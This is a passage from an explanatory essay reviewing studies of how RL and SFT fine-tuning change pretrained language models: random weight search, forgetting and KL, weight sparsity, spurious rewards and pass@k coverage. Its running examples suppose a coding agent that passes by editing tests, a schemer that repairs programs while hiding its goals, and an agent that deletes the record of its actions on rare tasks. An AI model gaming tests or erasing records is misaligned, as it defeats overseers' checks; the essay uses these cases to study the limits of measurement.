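| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 63.6 |

The two OLMo models are the same size, but one has already been trained to follow instructions. That model started 55 points ahead and finished at least 39 points ahead with every method Gan and Isola used. RandOpt added about 20 points to each model, while PPO, GRPO and ES narrowed the gap by adding 12 to 19 points to the weaker model and about 4 to 6 to the stronger one. The starting point clearly matters for the final score here, though partly just because one model was already much better at the task.

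Gan and Isola conclude that with a good enough pretrained model, it doesn't matter much which search method developers use. The last row is an exception. Starting from the same Llama model with the same training budget, ES gained about 50 points, while PPO and GRPO gained nothing. Other settings might have helped PPO and GRPO, but the example shows that the search method can still determine whether a run finds a nearby improvement.

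RandOpt's scores need some adjustment because it takes a vote among 50 answers to each question, while the PPO and GRPO scores in the table use only one. Gan and Isola acknowledge that this puts the other methods at a disadvantage, although people normally use those models without voting. When the models trained with PPO, GRPO and ES also voted, all three reached about 79 per cent on Countdown with the instruction-trained OLMo model, which removes much of RandOpt's lead. Gan and Isola also trained a single model to imitate the 50 voters. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the GSM8K score from 58.8 to 74.9 per cent, close to the 76.4 per cent from voting, but it required ordinary gradient training.

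Part of the improvement is also just better formatting. On GSM8K, the checker rejects a correct answer if the model writes it in the wrong format. Gan and Isola found that 19.0 percentage points of RandOpt's gain on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model came from fixing the format, and 12.3 came from solving problems that the original model got wrong. Formatting also accounted for a large part of GRPO's gains. It's less surprising that random changes can improve a model's score if much of the improvement only requires putting the answer in the right place.

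In a follow-up from August 2026, *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues ran RandOpt with 1,000 guesses to test how good the individual guesses are. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, the best single copy averaged 18.9 per cent, against 15.5 for the original, while a vote among the best 20 copies averaged 50.1. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the best copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the original. Most of the copies that Gan and Isola call experts may therefore be only a little better than the original, and most of the improvement may come from voting.

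Voting doesn't fully explain the result. The unaltered 3-billion-parameter model reached only 12.8 per cent on Countdown when Gan and Isola had it answer each question repeatedly and took a vote among its answers. The altered copies seem to make different mistakes, which a vote can cancel out.

Cendra and colleagues also tried a more efficient search, which uses the scores of earlier guesses to choose the next one. In one run on GSM8K, they ranked 200 copies by their score on the selection problems. Among the best copies, this score kept rising, up to 88 per cent, but accuracy on the test problems stayed at about 68 per cent. Beyond a certain point, selecting more strongly for reward only found copies that happened to suit the selection problems.

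The efficient search's results also depended on the random seed. In ten runs on the 3-billion-parameter model, the best copy from each run scored 19.7 per cent on average on the Countdown test, but one run found a copy that scored 34.5 per cent. Later runs failed to find the region around that copy again, even when they searched the same small subspace of the weights. A pretrained model can therefore have a very good solution nearby that most searches miss.

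### Equal scores and different behaviour

Gan and Isola scored 500 altered copies on seven tasks, including maths, programming, story writing and chemistry. Copies that did well on one task often did worse than the original on others. If some copies were better all round, a copy's rank on one task would predict its rank on the others, so Gan and Isola measured how much the rankings differed by subtracting their average correlation from 1. The result is 0 if every task ranks the copies identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated on average. This measure rose with model size.

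So two models can start from the same weights, stay close to them and get the same maths score, yet behave differently elsewhere. The same could be true of models trained with ES and gradient-based RL. ES resembles gradient-based RL in one respect, because it combines the scores of all its noisy copies into an estimate of the gradient. But the table compares models only on the task each was trained for. On the instruction-trained OLMo model, PPO reached 69 per cent and ES 71, and we can't tell from these scores whether the two models would respond alike to a chemistry question or to a chance to cheat. To find out, researchers would need to match models on their training score and then compare them in other situations.

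The sampling experiments therefore separate how to search from where to search, which critics of global reasoning sometimes confuse. Random guessing can compete with gradient descent near a large pretrained model but fails completely around an untrained one, which suggests that the region matters as well as the method. The success of random guessing near pretrained weights doesn't support arguments that count over all possible networks, because nearly all of those networks are far from the region searched.

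It does suggest a more modest kind of counting. For example, the coding agent's developers might make 5,000 altered copies, of which 500 pass many more tests than the original. They could then read the patches and find that 450 of these copies repair the programs and 50 edit the tests. This would give them an explicit reference distribution that reflects what this particular model learned in pretraining. Gan and Isola suggest that there may be thickets of personalities as well as of skills.

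Such a count could still mispredict a real training run. Gradient descent might tend to reach the rarer kind of solution, as it did in Pakman and colleagues' small-data experiments, and a long run might leave the neighbourhood. Gan and Isola found that the benefit of more guesses levels off, and they think larger improvements may require searching further away, where good solutions could again be rare. The count would also cover only what the copies do on the tests, so the 450 would include any schemer that repaired every program properly.

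## How far fine-tuning moves a pretrained model

A count of the solutions near a pretrained model can predict the result of training only if training stays near that model. Researchers check how far training moves a model by comparing it before and after fine-tuning. They measure how much the outputs changed, which weights changed, and which problems the model can still solve.

### Distance and forgetting

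In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL with SFT on four tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The RL runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings for each method and tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming.

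As RL improved a model's score on the new task, its scores on the old benchmarks hardly fell. SFT could reach similar scores on the new task, but the model lost old abilities. The loss was worst when the new task was maths, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop on the old benchmarks.

Of the measurements Shenfeld and colleagues tested, the best predictor of this forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model on prompts from the new task. Most of the evidence comes from a small network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. If the picture shows a 4, any even digit counts as a correct answer, so many different policies get a perfect score. The network had also learned to recognise clothes in pretraining, and they measured how much of this it forgot while training on digits alone. A curve fitted to the KL divergence explained 96 per cent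 of the variation in forgetting.

That figure is for the digit network only. For the language models, R² was 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. KL on the new task may also leave out more of what matters in a language model than in the digit network.

The distance the weights moved predicted forgetting much less well. In the digit network, three measures of that distance gave R² values between 0.34 and 0.58. Some runs moved the weights a long way but caused little forgetting, and others caused a lot of forgetting with only a small move.

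The digit network is simple enough that researchers can calculate which correct labels would require the smallest KL change. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network did about as well as RL. So SFT doesn't have to move a model far, and the choice of example answers can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

### Why RL stays close

RL is usually *on-policy*, which means the model trains on answers it has just generated. In RL the model also learns from its failures, whereas SFT uses only good examples. To see which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues tried two other methods on the chemistry task. One reinforced the model's own correct answers and ignored its failures, and it behaved much like ordinary RL. The other used both good and bad answers from outside sources and behaved much like SFT. Training on its own answers,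 rather than learning from failures, therefore seems to keep the model close to where it started.

Their theoretical explanation is easiest to see with the patient coding agent, which starts with 30 per cent honest fixes, 1 per cent exploits and 69 per cent failures. Many policies would pass the tests every time:

| Policy after training | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|
| Exploits only | 4.61 |
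| Honest fixes only | 1.20 |
| 97 per cent honest fixes, 3 per cent exploits | 1.17 |

The last policy keeps the original 30-to-1 ratio and has the smallest KL of any policy that always passes. We can produce it by sampling from the starting model and throwing away the failures. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient converges to the successful policy with the smallest KL if the reward is always 0 or 1 and the available policies form a suitably convex set.

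They acknowledge that real networks don't generally meet the second condition. The proof also assumes that each update fits the model's successful answers almost exactly. Ordinary policy gradient takes only a small step towards those answers, which widens the lead of the more common strategy, as we saw earlier. The agent might therefore end up closer to pure honesty than the theorem predicts. Its KL would be almost the same, so we couldn't tell from the KL whether the exploits had disappeared. The theorem also doesn't cover a scorer that rates exploits slightly higher than honest fixes.

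Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed that RL forgets less than SFT in Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained the Llama models to follow instructions. They also suggest that the result depends on the starting model. They represented a model's outputs as a bell curve over old knowledge, then trained it to cover a new task some distance away. When the model had only one curve, RL lost slightly more of the old knowledge than SFT did. When it started with a second curve nearer the new task, RL moved that one and left the old one mostly in place.

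One of their results fits the theory poorly. They sampled answers from the starting model, kept the correct ones, and used them for SFT. In principle, this gives the policy with the smallest KL, yet it caused more forgetting than RL for a similar gain. Perhaps the model fitted the sampled answers too closely and didn't learn the wider distribution they came from. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting substantially.

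The choice of prompts for measuring KL also matters. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on how much reward a model can lose on an old task, but the limit depends on KL measured on that old task. A small KL on the new task guarantees little about the old one unless the two sets of data are similar. Shenfeld and colleagues still found that KL on the new task predicted forgetting, though they say they don't yet know the mechanism. Their benchmarks test ordinary abilities, so we can't assume the relationship holds for an agent's behaviour when it gets an unusual chance to cheat.

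### Which weights change?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights appeared unchanged after RL, but only 6 to 15 per cent did after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Even in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through more than 8,000 steps of RL straight after pretraining, 86 per cent of the weights appeared unchanged.

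They then repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models matched the originals on 94 and 90.5 per cent of their weights and scored slightly higher on average. When they instead repeated a run with a different random seed, about 60 per cent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 37 per cent expected by chance. Which weights change is therefore partly predictable from the starting model, although the seed makes a considerable difference.

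Changing a small set of weights can still have wide effects. The changes were spread across nearly all the weight matrices, and within each matrix they had close to the maximum possible *rank*, so they could affect the matrix's response to almost any input direction.

Many of the "unchanged" weights may also have changed by amounts too small to be recorded. Most of these models store their weights in *bfloat16*, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart. If 20 training steps each add 0.000001 to a weight of 0.01, the weight should reach 0.01002, but bfloat16 rounds it back to its starting value. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a more precise format, the apparent sparsity vanished and performance stayed the same.

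Mukherjee and colleagues also counted any weight that moved by less than 0.00001 as unchanged, so a weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, therefore used a threshold proportional to the size of the weight. They still found far more unchanged weights after RL (36 to 92 per cent) than after SFT (0.6 to 18.8 per cent).

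Most of these comparisons use published models with different histories. In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After SFT, they trained the resulting model further on the same kind of maths prompts, either with RL or with *on-policy distillation*, in which the model writes its own answers and a stronger model gives feedback on every word fragment. RL left 77.2 per cent of the weights unchanged and distillation left 51.6 per cent, so two methods that both use the model's own answers can move it by quite different amounts. The SFT stage left only 8.1 per cent unchanged, but it started from the pretrained model and the other two started from the SFT model, so the comparison with SFT is not exact.

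### Three gates

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with three "gates":

1. On-policy RL changes the model's outputs only slightly at each step, which also limits how far the weights can move.
2. A pretrained weight matrix amplifies some directions of its input much more than others. Changing these *principal directions* would disturb the outputs a lot, so small updates mostly go elsewhere.
3. Bfloat16 hides the smallest changes, so a pattern of large and tiny updates looks like a pattern of updates and gaps.

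A larger learning rate made more of the changes visible, as it should if rounding alone were responsible. But rounding doesn't explain why separate runs tend to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues examined five RL runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, the sets of changed weights had an overlap of 0.55 to 0.60, where 1 means the sets are identical, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

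There is good evidence that RL leaves the principal directions mostly unchanged. Shen and colleagues found that, in a typical layer, SFT rotated them by more than 10 degrees, distillation by about 1 degree and RL by less than half a degree. Zhu and colleagues limited RL to chosen weights. Progress was slowest when they trained only the weights most involved in the principal directions. When they trained the remaining weights plus the smallest ones, about 70 per cent of the total, the run closely followed ordinary RL.

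To test whether the pretrained structure causes the pattern, Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model without changing what the model computes. They rotated the internal coordinates of both layers. In one, they also reordered the attention *heads*, which work side by side, and moved everything connected to them to match. After RL, the weights that changed in those two layers overlapped with those that changed in an ordinary run no more than chance would predict. The overlap stayed high in all the other layers.

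They call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the updates. It shows that the location of the updates depends on how the model's weights are arranged. But if RL always improves head 3, and someone moves head 3 to position 7, RL will change the weights at position 7 instead, and the overlap will fall even if the model learns exactly the same thing. Researchers would also have to compare the trained models' behaviour to find out whether the arrangement affects which solution RL reaches.

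### Is RL lazy?

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested whether fine-tuning is lazy by calculating the KL divergence between each fine-tuned model and the linear approximation around its starting weights:

| Starting model | Training | Data | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT | Mixed | 12.73 |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL | Maths | 0.06 |
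| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL | Code | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | Maths and code | 17.95 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | RL | Maths | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-4B | RL | Maths | 0.052 |

The gap is very large, but the runs aren't matched. The SFT run in the top row produced DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the starting point for the next two runs, so those runs began after SFT had already made its large changes. Only Qwen3-8B-Base appears with both methods, and even there the data differ. Nguyen and colleagues also don't match the runs for length or learning rate. The table is good evidence that these particular RL runs were close to linear, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from using RL.

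Shenfeld and colleagues made a fairer comparison of a related property by comparing RL and SFT models with similar accuracy on the new task. They measured how similar each model's representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs were to the original model's. The similarity was 0.94 for RL and 0.56 for SFT.

Even the small KL values can add up to a large total over a full answer, because they appear to be averages per token. At 0.05 per token, a 1,000-token answer has a total KL of about 50. A linear approximation could therefore predict each token well and still tend to write different answers from the real model.

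If RL is nearly lazy, the trained model should depend heavily on its starting point. Nguyen and colleagues demonstrate this with a small digit classifier whose pretraining they controlled. They made the most common digit appear about 16 times as often as the rarest in the pretraining data. RL from this pretrained network reduced the share of images that the network could classify correctly in at least one of several attempts, but RL on the same data from random weights did not. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer RL took to learn the rare digits.

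The paper calls this *primacy bias*, meaning that early learning gets in the way of later learning. The result supports critics of global selection reasoning because the outcome depended on where training began, even though the reward was the same.

### Which problems can the model still solve?

*Coverage*, or *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. It can reveal abilities that a model seldom uses. For example, a model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 72 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹²⁸) of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. RL can raise the single-attempt score while lowering coverage if it makes the model better at problems it could already solve but removes rare solutions to others.

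Nguyen and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models with RL on a set of maths problems. For some runs they used only the harder or easier problems, after removing those that a model still couldn't solve after RL on the full set. These are the results for 128 attempts, in per cent:

| Model and training data | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, before RL | 68.77 | 53.91 | 94.31 |
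| Qwen2.5, all problems | 67.87 | 48.83 | 93.24 |
| Qwen2.5, hard problems | 69.87 | 52.98 | 94.51 |
| Qwen2.5, easy problems | 66.38 | 49.18 | 92.47 |
| Llama 3.2, before RL | 61.01 | 51.37 | 91.30 |
| Llama 3.2, all problems | 50.36 | 51.04 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.2, hard problems | 57.8 | 51.61 | 89.1 |

Training on all the problems lowered coverage on every test for both models. Training on hard problems preserved more coverage in each case but usually added little. Qwen's gain on MATH-500 was about one problem in 500, and Llama lost coverage on two of the three tests. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the runs with different seeds, so the small differences may be due to chance, though Llama's 11-point fall on OlympiadBench is less likely to be.

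They then extended the Qwen run on hard problems from 512 steps to 2,048. Overall coverage fell because the model was forgetting how to solve easier problems, but coverage rose steadily on problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. The linear approximation also began to break down.

So a short run that stays close to its start may be a poor guide to a longer one. Local search can eventually leave the region where the linear approximation works, and here it found solutions that the original model had never produced in testing. The original model may still have had a very low probability of producing them, since no finite number of failed attempts can rule that out. Other studies of coverage vary the length of training and the type of problem more widely.

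### One push in the same direction

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, asked how much of fine-tuning consists of new computation. They used *LoRA*, a method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. If z(x) is the vector that reaches a matrix for input x, and μ is its average over many inputs, then LoRA adds

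ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ)

The term ΔW μ is the same for every input, and the rest varies. For example, if LoRA adds (10, 1) for one input and (10, −1) for another, the constant part is (10, 0), and only the small second component depends on the input.

Gröger and colleagues tested 18 language models on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. They replaced everything LoRA added with its constant part, one fixed vector per matrix. This change kept 85 per cent of LoRA's improvement, so most of the differences between the model's answers to different questions must come from computation the original model could already do.

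On these tasks, either the constant part or the rest could produce most of the improvement alone. Removing the constant part and keeping the rest preserved 61 per cent of the improvement, and two other ways of removing the constant part preserved 75 and 84 per cent, so it would be wrong to conclude that only 15 per cent of the improvement depended on the input.

The constant vectors kept less of the improvement when the original model couldn't have known the rule. They kept 74 per cent on a letter cipher and an arbitrary table of words that Gröger and colleagues made up, compared with 92 per cent on tasks the model already knew how to do, such as copying the input or returning its last word.

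They also trained constant vectors directly, one per layer. Average accuracy on the 17 tasks was 74.6 per cent, compared with 74.5 for LoRA and 62.0 for the original models. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the vectors contain only about 40,000 trained numbers.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model already contains the expertise and that fine-tuning only has to activate it. That fits the reasoning tasks well. But directly trained constant vectors also did as well as LoRA on the cipher and the word table, which the model can only have learned in fine-tuning, so the success of a constant vector doesn't by itself prove that an ability was there from the start. We also need to know whether the improvement extends to inputs that weren't in the training data, which is the test they propose. Their experiments also don't include long RL runs, where new strategies would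 have more time to develop.

If they are broadly right, a selection argument should give more weight to policies that the pretrained model can already carry out. For behaviours such as answering in a given language, format or *persona* (a character that the model has learned to produce from text), the constant part kept 88 per cent of the change. Giving these policies more weight helps with prediction but is not necessarily reassuring, because if pretraining has taught a model to write as a dishonest character, a very small change might be enough to bring that character out.

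### Small averages and rare behaviour

A small KL does rule out some changes. By Pinsker's inequality, if the average KL over whole answers is D, the frequency of any behaviour on those prompts can change by at most √(D/2). With D = 0.02, an agent that edited the tests in 5 per cent of tasks before fine-tuning can do so in at most 15 per cent afterwards.

But the limit is in percentage points, so it is of little use for rare behaviours. Raising the frequency of a disastrous action from one in a million to one in a thousand requires a KL of only about 0.006. By contrast, a model that used to choose evenly among five ways of opening an answer and now always uses the same one has a KL of at least 1.6, even though the change doesn't matter.

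A small average KL can also hide a large change in a particular situation. Suppose that one coding task in 10,000 gives the agent a chance to delete the record of what it did. On those tasks, the starting model deletes it 0.1 per cent of the time and the trained model deletes it 99 per cent of the time. The two models behave identically on everything else. The KL on those rare tasks is about 6.8, but the average over all tasks is less than 0.001. Over a million tasks, the trained model would delete the record about 99 times, while the starting model would probably never do it.

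A developer who measured KL only on those tasks would see the change immediately. But the developer has to think of the situation first, and the training prompts may not include it.

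## Experiments that vary the base model, the length of training and the seed

Researchers have to train again with a different base model or seed to find out what the same reward would have done to another model, or whether a second run would have ended the same way. Comparing one model before and after fine-tuning doesn't show either.

### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and five different rewards. The model started at 49.4 per cent on MATH-500. After 300 steps, it had improved with all five:

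| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (half of all answers, at random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in the required box | 13.8 |

The random reward contains no information about mathematics, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The wrong-answer reward may be partly informative, since Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them also rewarded mostly sound reasoning.

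Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, by contrast, mostly stayed level or got worse with the random and wrong-answer rewards, although the OLMo 2 models still improved considerably when rewarded for correct answers.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to one habit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program as part of its answer and then predicts what the program would output, since it has no way to run it. These are the figures for four models before RL, in per cent, with the last column in percentage points:

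| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without | Change when made to use Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 | −2.8 |

The two maths models do much better when they write code, and the other two do much worse. The last column shows what happened when Shao and colleagues, instead of training the models, made each one begin its answer with a statement that it would use Python.

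Random rewards raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained code to 95.6 per cent. If the model had stayed as accurate as before on answers with code and on answers without it, this increase would have raised its score to about 59.5 per cent, accounting for roughly half of the actual gain. Other habits must account for the rest, and Shao and colleagues mention that RL also made the model repeat itself less.

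They then changed the reward so that only answers without Python could earn it. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as expected if the earlier gain came from writing more code. The ordinary format and wrong-answer rewards had made OLMo2-7B-SFT worse, but it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively, when those rewards were limited to answers without code. So the same uninformative reward can help or harm a model depending on what the model already tends to do.

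### How noise strengthens a habit

If rewards are random, an answer's average advantage is zero, so the updates that make it more likely and those that make it less likely should cancel out. Shao and colleagues argue that this is prevented by *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how much the model changes between one batch of answers and the next.

In their runs, clipping begins when a token's probability has moved more than 20 per cent from its value when the model wrote the answer. Clipping then cancels any push that would move the probability further in the same direction, but still allows pushes in the opposite direction.

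A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper clipping limit of 1.02. No probability can reach that limit, so clipping never limits this token's rise and sometimes helps it recover from a fall. A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, and clipping acts on it in both directions. Over many updates, common tokens therefore tend to become more common. When Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement.

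In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised the paper to make clipping the main explanation. They now warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect any improvement in ability.

Clipping acts on every model in the same way, but the behavior it strengthens depends on the base model. A better reward weakens this dependence. When correct answers earned the reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also wrote more code at first, then gradually less as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. Random rewards did not favor this shift away from code.

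### Had the model seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer another explanation, which is that Qwen2.5 may have memorized the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6 per cent of the problems and gave the right answer for 53.6 per cent. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a set of problems published in May 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5, the Qwen model reproduced the missing text for none of the problems and answered 2 per cent correctly.

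The model had therefore almost certainly seen much of the test in pretraining. A random reward could raise its score by making it more likely to recall answers it had memorised. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, a difficult American school competition, also suggest this. On the 2024 questions, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each added about 10 points, compared with 15 for rewarding correct answers. On the 2025 questions, which were written after the models came out, the rewards not based on correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

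Wu and colleagues also found that, before RL, the model does much better without the standard chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking. Much of the apparent improvement from RL only raised the model to the level it could already reach without the template.

To test the rewards on problems that no model could have memorised, they generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps and trained on 700 of each. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random ones gave unstable results with little or no benefit, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B eventually outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the starting model, but a Llama model trained the same way didn't.

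This comparison changes more than whether the model has seen the questions. Long arithmetic is unlike most competition problems, and the correct reward gave partial credit for answers close to the right one. Wu and colleagues show that random rewards don't help a model on all the mathematics it is good at. They don't show that memory explains the whole effect on MATH-500, and the result of telling the model to use Python suggests that habits of reasoning also matter there.

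*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internals of Qwen models and attributes the gains to memorisation shortcuts that RL activates. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards, which assumes part of the conclusion. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly make the model's choices less varied, and its authors believe that their training data did not overlap with Qwen's. That would help, but the test questions could still have leaked.

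Pretraining can leave a model with a good habit or a memorised answer, and either can determine what a weak reward achieves. The difference between them matters little for where training ends up, because both are properties of the starting model. On the new arithmetic problems, by contrast, the reward alone was enough to predict whether the model would improve, though the starting model still affected how far it got.

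### Teaching a model new habits before RL

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides their reasoning habits, so in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) altered a single model and repeated the same RL on it.

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B each trained for 250 steps of PPO on the Countdown number puzzles. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama only about 30.

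Even before RL, Qwen more often than Llama checked its results, backtracked (dropped a failing approach and tried another), set subgoals and worked backwards from the target. Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama a small amount of SFT on solutions that showed these behaviors, which they call *priming*. After priming with examples that included backtracking, Llama improved as much as Qwen in the same RL.

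To test whether Llama had just learned to write longer answers, Gandhi and colleagues primed it with placeholder text of the same length, and it stayed at about 30 to 35 per cent after RL. They also tested whether it had picked up the right answers from the examples, using examples that had the right habits but reached wrong answers. Llama did as well with these as with correct examples.

They also tried to create the habits in a less specialised way. They divided mathematical web pages by whether they contained these habits, then had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets in the same format, with 8.3 million tokens in each. After further pretraining on the set with the habits, Llama improved as much as Qwen did in RL, but it improved little after further pretraining on the other set. Since the same model rewrote both sets, a general Qwen style can't explain the difference.

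This is strong evidence that the outcome depends on the starting point, because the network and the RL stayed the same while the habits changed. But RL also selected among the habits. When the priming examples showed all four, training strengthened checking and backtracking while subgoals and working backwards faded. Subgoals and working backwards each survived when the examples paired them with backtracking alone. Whether a habit lasts therefore depends both on whether it earns reward and on which other habits the model could use instead.

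Gandhi and colleagues show that priming makes a large difference over 250 steps, which is a short run. They don't show that an unprimed model could never catch up. If Llama backtracked even occasionally and sometimes succeeded as a result, longer training might strengthen the habit and narrow the gap.

### Does RL find new solutions?

If RL can only strengthen what a model already does, the starting model sets a limit on what training can produce. Pass@k offers a way to test this. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model (the model before RL) solves one in 30 per cent of attempts and the other in 2 per cent. RL changes these figures to 90 and 0 per cent. The average pass@k, in per cent, is then:

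| Attempts per problem (k) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16 | 42 | 64 | 99.7 |
| After RL | 45 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The trained model is far ahead with one attempt, but has fallen behind by 16.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The RL models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On another, the problems that an RL model could solve were nearly a subset of those its base could solve.

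Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, since wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable GSM8K problems. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems, and the RL model for 23. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

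A comparison of six RL algorithms found only small differences between them. Adding a small KL penalty left the single-attempt score about the same but greatly lowered pass@128, even though we might expect the penalty to protect rare solutions. Sampling more varied answers from the RL model recovered only part of the lost coverage.

Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained by SFT on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Its coverage did exceed the base model's, at every number of attempts. So small steps from a pretrained model can lead to solutions it rarely or never produced, if the training data contains them. The limit that Yue and colleagues found applies to a model that learns from its own attempts.

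Longer training narrowed coverage in their main experiment. The single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell. They leave open whether much larger runs would eventually overtake the base model. Nguyen and colleagues' run of 2,048 steps gives some reason to think they would, at least on hard problems.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, track which correct solutions a model keeps, gains and loses during RL. They conclude that current methods can make a model more reliable where it already succeeds, but can also make it lose access to other correct solutions. They also find that a model's wording can become more varied while its final answers become less varied, so varied wording is not a reliable sign that the model is still exploring.

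### Absent or just very rare?

Yue and colleagues point out that with enough attempts, even choosing tokens completely at random would eventually produce a correct solution. But training can find a correct solution only if the base model produces one often enough.

If the base model fails at a problem 1,024 times in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident that its chance of success on each attempt is below about 0.3 per cent, but we can't tell whether it is one in ten thousand or one in a billion. In some of their experiments, Yue and colleagues trained on 2,000 problems, using 128 per step and sampling eight answers to each. At that rate, the model attempts each problem 256 times in 500 steps. If its chance of success on each attempt is one in a million, it will almost certainly not find the solution by luck during the run.

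A model can learn to solve a problem without first finding the whole solution by luck, if RL on easier problems makes it more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so a test with 128 attempts would usually miss it. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 95 per cent, the model solves the whole problem 60 per cent of the time. Wu, Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for how Qwen surpassed its best attempts on the arithmetic problems.

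*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which the base model failed on every attempt. With an all-or-nothing reward, every answer gets 0, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. The paper's method starts by giving credit for partial success and switches to an all-or-nothing reward later. Performance then jumped from failure to mastery. The new strategies carried over well to some related problems, including new combinations of familiar parts, but not to problems that needed a fundamentally different approach.

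The same paper found that RL mainly sharpened existing skills on easier problems or with weaker training methods, so its results contradict Yue and colleagues less directly than they first seem to. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond its base, using a curriculum, which is a chosen order for the training material.

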